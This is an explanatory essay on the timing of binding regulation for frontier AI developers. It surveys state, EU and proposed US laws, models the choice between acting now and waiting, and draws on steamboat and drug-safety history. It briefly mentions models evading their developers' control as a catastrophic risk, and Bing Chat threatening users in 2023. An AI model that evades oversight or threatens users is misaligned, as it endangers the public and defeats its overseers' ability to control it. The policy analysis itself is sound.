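# When to Regulate Frontier AI Developers: Timing and Triggers for Binding Oversight

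## What binding oversight is, and which rules are already in force

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A general-purpose model, which statutes usually call a foundation model, learns from very broad data and can do many different tasks, from writing software to answering chemistry questions. Training a frontier model can take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, so few companies do it, and a law aimed at them can exempt nearly all other software firms.

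Governments have singled out frontier developers because their models might cause extreme harm. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a 2023 white paper, defined frontier models by this danger, giving as examples designing chemical weapons, exploiting holes in safety-critical software and evading human control. Toner and Fist, who wrote up a series of expert workshops the same year, preferred to define them as models at or beyond the current cutting edge, noting that a fixed risk threshold would eventually include models far behind the state of the art. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the dispute by using computing power and revenue, which are easier to measure than danger.

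Binding external regulation means legal duties that a body outside the company enforces. Until the second half of 2025, frontier developers in the United States and Europe managed catastrophic risk almost entirely under their own policies. People disagree about how soon law should replace those policies, and the disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing the different things a law might require.

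### What each kind of duty compels

No outside authority compels a company to keep a voluntary commitment. The company writes the policy, for instance a promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, and can rewrite it. Such promises still have some worth, since they created the practice that later laws copied. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings that open SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). It credited the major developers with making published safety frameworks an industry practice, but said that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

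SB 53 imposes transparency duties on large developers. A developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

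SB 53 requires more than transparency. A large developer must also follow the framework it has published, and can be fined for breaching it. But the developer, rather than the state, decides what goes into the framework. It sets its own capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability, shown in tests, at which further safeguards apply. It can also loosen these thresholds, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

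An audit duty requires an outsider to check a company's account of itself. The clearest example is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Once a year, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor and give it access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer can insist that auditors work on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

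Under the Illinois act, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor does not certify that the model is safe, and a bad audit report does not by itself stop a release.

Under a licensing regime, a developer may not proceed until an authority approves. Anderljung and colleagues raised the idea of licences for deployment, and possibly for development, but left open whether such a regime was warranted or feasible at the time. Toner and Fist listed licences among the requirements that would be difficult to implement in 2023, because best practice in risk management was immature, agencies lacked expertise, and a heavy regulatory burden might drive developers to build systems that fell outside the rules. They thought a registry of large models, with reporting to the government,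 was ready to use, but they listed mandatory audits only as worth further study.

Under a power to halt, a developer can go ahead without prior approval, but an authority can order it to stop. If the regulator does nothing, the developer can release the model, whereas under a licensing rule it could not. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a power to halt. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

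### Three questions of timing

People who argue about whether to regulate "now" may have different decisions in mind. A legislature has to decide when to pass a law, when the duties in that law begin, and, if the law includes severe powers such as a halt order, when an official may use them. These times can be years apart.

Lead time is the time between the decision to regulate and the moment the rules work in practice. In Illinois, both houses had passed SB 315 by 29 May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates the governor's signature to 6 July. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't apply until 1 January 2028, about eighteen months after the signature, and the first audit reports will come later still. California's lead time was much shorter. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September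 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Presumably it helped that SB 53 required documents that the leading companies were already writing, whereas an annual audit needs auditors who know the subject.

A sunrise clause delays an enacted duty until a later date or until a condition is met. Almost all the sunrise clauses in current laws use calendar dates. A legislature could instead use a trigger, which is a condition set in advance that starts, tightens or ends a legal duty or power once it is met. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act would work this way, because the power would exist once the law took effect but the Secretary could not use it without the finding of imminent risk. A lawmaker can therefore favour passing a statute early and still want its harshest provisions to go unused for years.

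### The law in December 2026

Four laws place duties directly on frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. California has also passed two laws about the people who will audit AI systems.

In the table, a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. The compute and revenue figures are coverage thresholds, which determine which companies or models a law applies to.

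| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties for models with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; for systemic-risk models also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
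| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Much as in California; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
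| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much as in California; incident reports within 72 hours; annual independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and bodies that choose to seek designation as verifiers | Set up a system for designating independent verification organisations | 1 January 2027; agency to act by 1 January 2028 | No fine on developers |
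| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register with the state; meet independence standards | 1 January 2029 for registration | Removal from the register; referral for enforcement |

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has the widest reach. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The duty to reduce risks goes beyond disclosure because it regulates the provider's conduct. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

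The European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall it, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Of the laws in the table, this one comes closest to granting a power to halt. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so this is not a licensing system.

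The three American state laws share a template centred on "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that is already public in much the same form does not count.

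SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The framework and risk summary requirements apply only to large developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The $1 million civil penalty also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report a critical safety incident would break the law without facing that penalty. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

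The American fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of that revenue, although several violations would add up. Under the EU act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, or 3%. If the state laws change developers' behaviour, publicity and the wish to avoid a lawsuit will probably matter more than the fines.

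New York lawmakers amended the state's act after the governor had signed it. The Daily Herald places the signing in late 2025, about the same time as California's. Levi and colleagues describe a New York law that covers only models with over $100 million in compute costs and sets the threshold for catastrophe at 100 people. Those figures come from the bill as the legislature first passed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares Illinois's law with the amended New York act, S.8828, and treats the New York definitions and thresholds as closely matching California's. The table follows Davis Wright Tremaine because the firm used the amended version. The firm finds no audit requirement or whistleblower protection in the New York act, while Illinois's law has both.

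Most provisions of the Illinois law start in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. From then on, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The framework and audit requirements start in 2028. A summary by Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, can be read as delaying incident reports until 2028 as well, but the bill doesn't attach that date to them. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered.

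California's two auditing laws, both from September 2026, impose less on developers than their subject might suggest. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a process for designating expert bodies that assess AI risks. The framework is voluntary, according to a release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under an early version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. That presumption is no longer in the legislative digest of the enacted version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), so companies have less reason to volunteer.

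California's AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must register before selling or conducting the audits it covers, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. Lawmakers dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have barred auditors from accepting such a job for twelve months after the audit. The Illinois audit duty begins a year before California's registration rule, so firms that no state has registered may well conduct the first mandatory audits.

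Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States has a national statute on frontier developers. The British Parliament had passed none as of September 2026, and the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), dated 1 December, relays a report that one of the bill's authors was still reworking the text.

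All three state laws allow a developer to comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

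## Deciding whether to act now or wait

The US Congress and the British Parliament could pass laws on frontier developers now or wait until they know more. California, New York and Illinois face the same choice about stricter duties such as licensing. Which course is safer depends on what a government would learn by waiting and how much it could still change by then.

### Early ignorance and late rigidity

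In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, a society can easily change its course but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, other technologies and industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, it was hard to do much about it.

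Collingridge advised keeping control possible by choosing whatever is easiest to correct, meaning that people find a mistake quickly and can undo it cheaply. He admitted that such flexibility usually costs a lot. Croy objects that someone who can predict nothing can't tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. A planner in 1908 who had no idea of smog, for example, could not have set a budget for monitoring it. Croy thinks dangers can be predicted to varying degrees, and that the case for going slowly gets stronger as they become easier to predict.

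Frontier AI falls in the middle. Lawmakers can name the harms they fear, as California did when it listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in SB 53, but they can't say how likely these are. A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compares the Collingridge dilemma with about forty years of risk management and finds it weaker than Collingridge thought. Governments have coped well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, and with dangerous systems run by a small number of competent organisations. They have done worse with technologies that cause harm in new ways, and with those that are a loose set of capabilities under one name. The article puts artificial intelligence in this last group.

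Frontier models fit more than one of these descriptions. An AI-assisted cyberattack does damage in ways security agencies already understand, so waiting would teach them relatively little about what to do. A model that evades its developer's control would be a new kind of failure, so rules to prevent it are more likely to be ineffective. But frontier models are easier to supervise than most software because few companies train them.

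### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. A government that postpones a costly rule may learn that the rule was unnecessary. Waiting has this value only if useful information arrives while the government can still act on it.

Irreversible harm can reverse the argument. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. A developer can build later but can't restore the area after building, so uncertainty is a reason to wait, even for someone indifferent to risk. Both sides of the AI debate can use this reasoning. Supporters of early rules point out that nobody can take back the release of a dangerous model. Opponents worry more that a law will be hard to undo, because legislatures seldom repeal one.

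A two-period example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that rules cost society 10 whenever a government adopts them, and that rules adopted now would prevent the harm completely. With probability 0.2, the technology proves dangerous and threatens a loss of 100. If the government waits and no danger appears, society bears no cost. If danger does appear, the rules still cost 10 but avert only a share *s* of the loss.

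- Expected cost of acting now: 10
- Expected cost of waiting: 0.2 × [10 + 100 × (1 − *s*)] = 22 − 20*s*

Acting now costs 10, while waiting costs 22 − 20*s* on average, where *s* is the share of the loss that late action averts. Waiting therefore has the lower expected cost if late action averts more than 60% of the loss. The expected cost of waiting is 6 if late action averts 80% of the loss and 16 if it averts 30%. In general, waiting has the lower expected cost when *s* > 1 − *c*(1 − *p*)/(*pL*), where *c* is the cost of the rules, *p* is the probability of danger and *L* is the loss.

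| Change to the example | Waiting pays if late action averts more than |
|---|---|
| No change | 60% |
| Probability of danger 0.1 | 10% |
| Probability of danger 0.5 | 90% |
| Loss of 1,000 | 96% |
| Rules cost 2 | 92% |
| Rules cost 20 | 20% |
| Government recovers half the cost of early rules if no danger appears | 80% |

If the probability of danger is below about 9%, waiting is the better choice even when late action achieves nothing. At 50%, waiting is better only if late action is nearly perfect. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the danger is five times as likely as the other does.

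The cost of the rule matters just as much. A duty to publish a safety framework might cost 2 on this scale and a licensing system 20, so a government facing the same danger could sensibly adopt the publication duty now and wait on licensing. The last row of the table covers repeal. A sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it, lowers the cost of acting early if it actually ends rules that turn out to be unnecessary.

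The example favors acting now because it assumes that early rules work perfectly. If they avert only 70% of the loss, because nobody yet knows what to require, acting now costs 16 on average, and waiting is better if late action averts more than 30%. In general, with the example's other numbers, anyone arguing for acting now has to show that early rules would avert at least 40 percentage points more of the loss than late ones.

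### A model with gradual learning

In the example, a government learns everything at once. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) works out what a society should do if it learns slowly. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors can't switch back to the old one.

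Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster is coming. The probability that one is, *μ*, falls by Bayes's rule as time passes without a disaster: d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*), where *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming at all. In the numerical illustration, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes twenty years to arrive on average. By the formula, one quiet year lowers the probability only to about 19%, and twenty quiet years lower it to about 8%. On these assumptions, a legislature gains very little reassurance by waiting a year.

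A sector should switch when its gain today exceeds the loss it risks:

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) − (*α* − *δ*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and the old technology, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, *α* is how well the new technology suits the sector, *δ* is the damage it would do there after a disaster, and *ρ* is society's discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, where *η* is the probability that it can't switch back. The bracketed term is what the trapped sector would lose from then on.

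Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where the potential damage is smallest, and usually speed up only once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. More surprisingly, when the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption, at least after an initial period. This is because a more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of them.

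Acemoglu and Lensman quantify this by assuming damage of one to five times a sector's output and a one-in-two chance of being unable to switch back. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. At 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Solving their condition with the same values shows that the first sectors should switch after about 9 years in the fast case and 18 in the slow one, so faster growth means adoption starts earlier but finishes later. Where potential damage is small relative to output, faster growth means faster adoption.

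In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. The remedies include taxing each sector's use of the technology and barring its use until a later date in the sectors where it could do the most harm. This gives some support to early rules on the most dangerous uses, but much less to a general halt. The model describes how a technology spreads through an economy, so it offers little guidance on the training of new models by a few companies. Its estimates of delays in decades are not a reliable timetable either, because Acemoglu and Lensman set the disaster probability by doubling experts' median estimate of existential risk and call the true values hugely uncertain.

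The model's conclusion also depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans shows that if people instead discover harms by using AI, the conclusion generally reverses, and faster adoption is better because it reveals problems sooner. This is persuasive for visible and reparable harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but much less so for a harm that could kill thousands of people the first time anyone observes it. A government would want to learn about that kind of danger from tests before release.

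### Leaving it to existing law

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation," under which companies may build and release AI without prior approval, while the government enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards. The venture capitalist Martin Casado similarly argues that new rules should wait until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it poses beyond that of existing computer systems.

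People can favor waiting even if they think AI could cause harm. In the two-period example, waiting is the better choice if harm is unlikely, if rules are expensive, or if courts and regulators can repair most of the damage afterwards. Supporters of waiting can also point to heavy regulation of nuclear power, which may have caused many deaths by keeping dirtier fuels in use.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in their AI governance essay *Radical Optionality*, reply that the case for permissionless innovation tacitly depends on doubts about how capable AI will become. They point out that hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and that a transformative AI system might have comparable military uses. They also doubt that present liability law gives developers enough reason to be careful. The weapons analogy won't persuade sceptics, because it assumes capabilities they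 dispute. But it does show that supporters of permissionless innovation who expect such systems soon need to explain why the market should be left to handle them.

### Strict rules now

The precautionary principle has several versions. The most extreme forbids any activity that might endanger the public until whoever proposes it has proved it safe. For frontier AI, that would mean a ban or a licensing system like the one for medicines. The European Union uses a milder version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against the drawbacks of not regulating. Under a third version, which applies only to catastrophes, even a tiny probability of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit.

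Winter and Bullock reject the extreme form because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They respond to the argument from extinction that advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the stakes are unbounded on both sides. They add that authoritarian states would continue the research anyway.

The two-period example supports part of this reply. With a loss of 1,000, early rules are worth adopting if they avert just four percentage points more of it than late rules would. But a large loss also makes mistakes more harmful. If early rules drove development to less careful companies or countries and so raised the danger by a few points, they would be much worse than no rules. Large stakes make it urgent to get the rules right, but a legislature can't determine from the stakes alone which rules those are.

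*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the argument that a country can protect itself from foreign rivals by giving up safety rules for speed. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues, partly from research on environmental regulation, that good rules often help innovation.

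Abiri makes a good case that a lead in AI is not worth deregulating for. His evidence gives weaker support to strict rules in one country. If a rival can catch up within months, holding back American models may delay a danger by only months. Research on pollution standards is also weak evidence about the cost of requiring a licence before a company may train a model.

Even a delay that every country observed would help only if people used the time well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a single AI developer that faces two kinds of danger. The first builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability, and the second comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Slowing down prolongs the first and does nothing directly about the second. But it also gives safety research more time before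 each new capability arrives, which can make a slowdown worthwhile.

### Preparing first

Winter and Bullock offer a way between these positions. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, and meanwhile to spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well. They rest the case on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, defined as AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
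- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

Whether a government can safely put off preparing depends mostly on whether it could hire experts and set up secure testing within weeks of an alarm. Experience so far suggests that it couldn't. Winter and Bullock report that both the American and European governments struggle to fill AI posts, since private pay can be many times higher. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, has roughly a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

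"Capacity before duties" is a fair label for the proposal if "duties" means limits on what a company may build or release. Winter and Bullock want some binding law immediately. Developers would have to publish safety information and send more sensitive details to the government, and employees who report dangers would have legal protection. Independent audits would follow. They note that a company could probably have legally released a model as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone.

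In the two-period example, preparation raises the share of the loss that late rules avert. If spending 1 now raises that share from 40% to 80%, the expected cost of waiting, including preparation, falls from 14 to 7, which is less than the cost of 10 for acting now. If the same spending raises the share only to 60%, the total is 11, and the government should act now instead. Preparing is therefore almost always better than waiting idly, but it is better than imposing strict rules now only if it makes late action work well.

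There are two reasons to doubt that it would. Preparation gives a government staff and information, but an agency also needs legal authority before it can stop anyone, and Winter and Bullock stress how rarely Congress passes laws. They support flexible powers for agencies but leave out a broad expansion of emergency powers because they fear a government would abuse them, and they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. A well-informed regulator might then see a danger coming and still have to ask Congress for authority to respond.

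The other doubt is about when preparation should end. Winter and Bullock write that stricter rules may become necessary once transformative systems are "imminent or underway", but developers and their critics could argue for years about whether that moment had come. Winter and Bullock do mention rules with triggers, which deserve a larger part in the plan. A legislature that had already enacted such a rule would not have to repeat the whole argument during a crisis.

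### How much evidence a law needs

Many opponents of early rules say they want AI policy to rest on evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom said so in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on catastrophic risk. The same year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wrote that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from ever appearing, because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Without a legal duty to record dangers, firms have a reason not to, since anyone suing them could use the records in court. A good safety record can also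 mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

They also see a resemblance to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research in order to delay regulation. They found that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong, since people with an interest in delay are sometimes right that a rule is premature. A more serious problem is that Bommasani and his co-authors set four milestones for research and policy, such as a taxonomy of risks, without making clear what would count as reaching them. Calls for more evidence could therefore continue indefinitely.

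Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them register models or report incidents. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing knowledge. In February 2025, they judged that the United States had fully met only one of their fifteen goals for process rules, the creation of a government AI institute. California has since enacted several of the others, including incident reporting and published risk assessments.

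Those who prefer to wait answer that laws made without evidence fail to work as intended and then stay in force. Winter and Bullock mention a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. In AI, they point to SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Correcting the threshold would have taken a new bill, so Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such definitions.

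This objection also applies to process rules, because a reporting duty with the wrong threshold makes the wrong companies report. But a poorly targeted reporting rule does less damage. It creates some unnecessary paperwork and misses some models, whereas a poorly targeted licensing rule can keep a harmless product off the market or give false assurance about a dangerous one. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, which seems right for registration but not for everything on their list. Independent risk assessments are expensive, and regulators learn little from reports that no qualified official reads.

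On specific kinds of rule, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence before a government adopts policies that commit it heavily, while the duties Casper's group wants would commit it to little. Winter and Bullock distrust early regulation but support many of the same reporting duties as Casper's group. The serious dispute is over licences, limits on release and orders to halt.

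### Disagreements of fact and of value

Much of the disagreement among these writers is about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how much of the harm late rules could prevent, how quickly rivals catch up, and how often legislatures repair a bad law. Researchers can narrow some of these differences by, for example, studying the results of late regulation in other industries and testing how dangerous new models are.

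The probability of catastrophe is harder to estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, call such estimates meaningless for artificial general intelligence because there are no past cases to calibrate against. If they are right, the 0.2 in the two-period example isn't even a rough guess, and a legislature has to fall back on some default. Winter and Bullock presume that new technology usually does good in the long run, while supporters of the precautionary principle presume harm until someone proves otherwise. History can inform the choice of default, but the choice also depends on people's values because it determines who must prove their case and who is harmed by a mistake.

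People can favor caution without being unusually afraid of risk. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is indifferent to risk but still adopts a new technology slowly, purely because some damage is permanent. Two people with the same attitude to risk may therefore disagree about timing because only one of them expects that society could undo the harm. They could in principle settle that disagreement by looking at particular harms. For instance, a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

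Other disagreements would remain no matter how much evidence emerged. People differ on how to weigh the deaths a powerful technology might cause against the cures it might bring, how much present users should give up to protect later generations, and whom to trust with power. Someone who mainly fears an overbearing government will want to withhold the authority to halt a model, even if that reduces safety, while someone more worried about a reckless company will want to grant it early.

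## What earlier industries show about delay

History can help us estimate how much harm a late law can still prevent. For decades, American lawmakers left steamboats, medicines and cigarettes largely to the companies that made or ran them, but they put nuclear reactors under federal control before anyone had built a commercial one. The cases differ in how long lawmakers waited, what people learned in the meantime, and what finally led lawmakers to act.

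### Steamboat boilers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in June 1816, aboard the Washington near Marietta, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1824 the Aetna blew up in New York harbor, killing 13 people. A bill promptly followed but failed soon after it left committee. In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor near Memphis killed about 60. The government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study why boilers burst, but Congress rejected a safety bill in 1832.

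The Senate passed a new bill early in 1838, and that April the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) puts the death toll at 151, while *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* (Voulgaris) puts it at 136. The House then passed the bill, and it became law in July.

The U.S. Congress's *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* was a weak law that required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, but the owners paid them $5 a visit, and the act set no test for a boiler to pass. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also relied on the courts. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show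 otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

The U.S. act of 30 August 1852 was much more exact. It required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and it capped the working pressure of a standard high-pressure boiler at 110 pounds per square inch. The government also began to pay for inspections and to license engineers and pilots. A run of disasters preceded the vote, but accounts of the death toll conflict. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in eight months, whereas Langlois and colleagues' figures imply 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852.

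Langlois and colleagues assessed the two acts by estimating explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers. They detected no effect from the 1838 act, but after the 1852 act, from 1853 to 1860, the rate averaged slightly more than a third of what the earlier trend predicted. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper is a first draft with only eight years of data after the 1852 act, but the act appears effective in both statistical models they tried.

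Travel had also been getting safer without an effective law. Builders improved their boilers, and the explosion rate fell by about nine-tenths between 1825 and 1852. But traffic grew about fortyfold over the same years, so the number of explosions rose from 4 to 16 a year. Whether legislators saw the problem as getting worse would have depended on whether they counted disasters or looked at the risk per journey.

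Still, based on the paper's rates, about 2,300 people died in boiler explosions on the western rivers during the delay, from 1833 to 1852. The bill that failed in 1832 would have funded inspections and banned raising steam in a stopped boat without enough water in the boiler. The 1852 act dealt with both problems.

Congress did learn something by waiting. Pumps that could feed a boiler while the boat stood at the dock came into wide use only shortly before 1852, so the rule on water would have been harder to obey in 1832. The Franklin Institute's experiments also disproved several popular theories about explosions, but the Institute had finished them by 1836. It printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of the findings until the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in 1849.

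### Medicines

Congress considered more than a hundred food and drug bills between 1880 and 1906 before it passed a general law, the 1906 Food and Drugs Act. Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago meatpacking plants, published early that year, helped it pass. The act banned adulterated and misbranded products but did not require anyone to test a medicine. A 1912 amendment outlawed false claims of a cure, but only if the government could prove that the seller intended to defraud. FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981) explains that a seller who believed in his useless remedy could therefore keep selling it.

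In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) persuaded the new Roosevelt administration to seek a stronger law. Industry and advertisers defeated the first bill, and its successor spent years in Congress. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had used safely as a tablet. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

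In 1937, selling a toxic drug was legal in the United States. The FDA could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it did not (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to act. The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and, with help from state and local officials, recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

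A law President Roosevelt signed in June 1938 required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used that law to refuse approval for thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

Thalidomide nevertheless led to another law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing a bill that grew out of hearings on drug prices, and by his own account it was losing momentum in July 1962. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, he alerted the press to the drug's effects to revive the bill. Congress passed it that autumn without its price controls, and its main new requirement was proof that a drug works.

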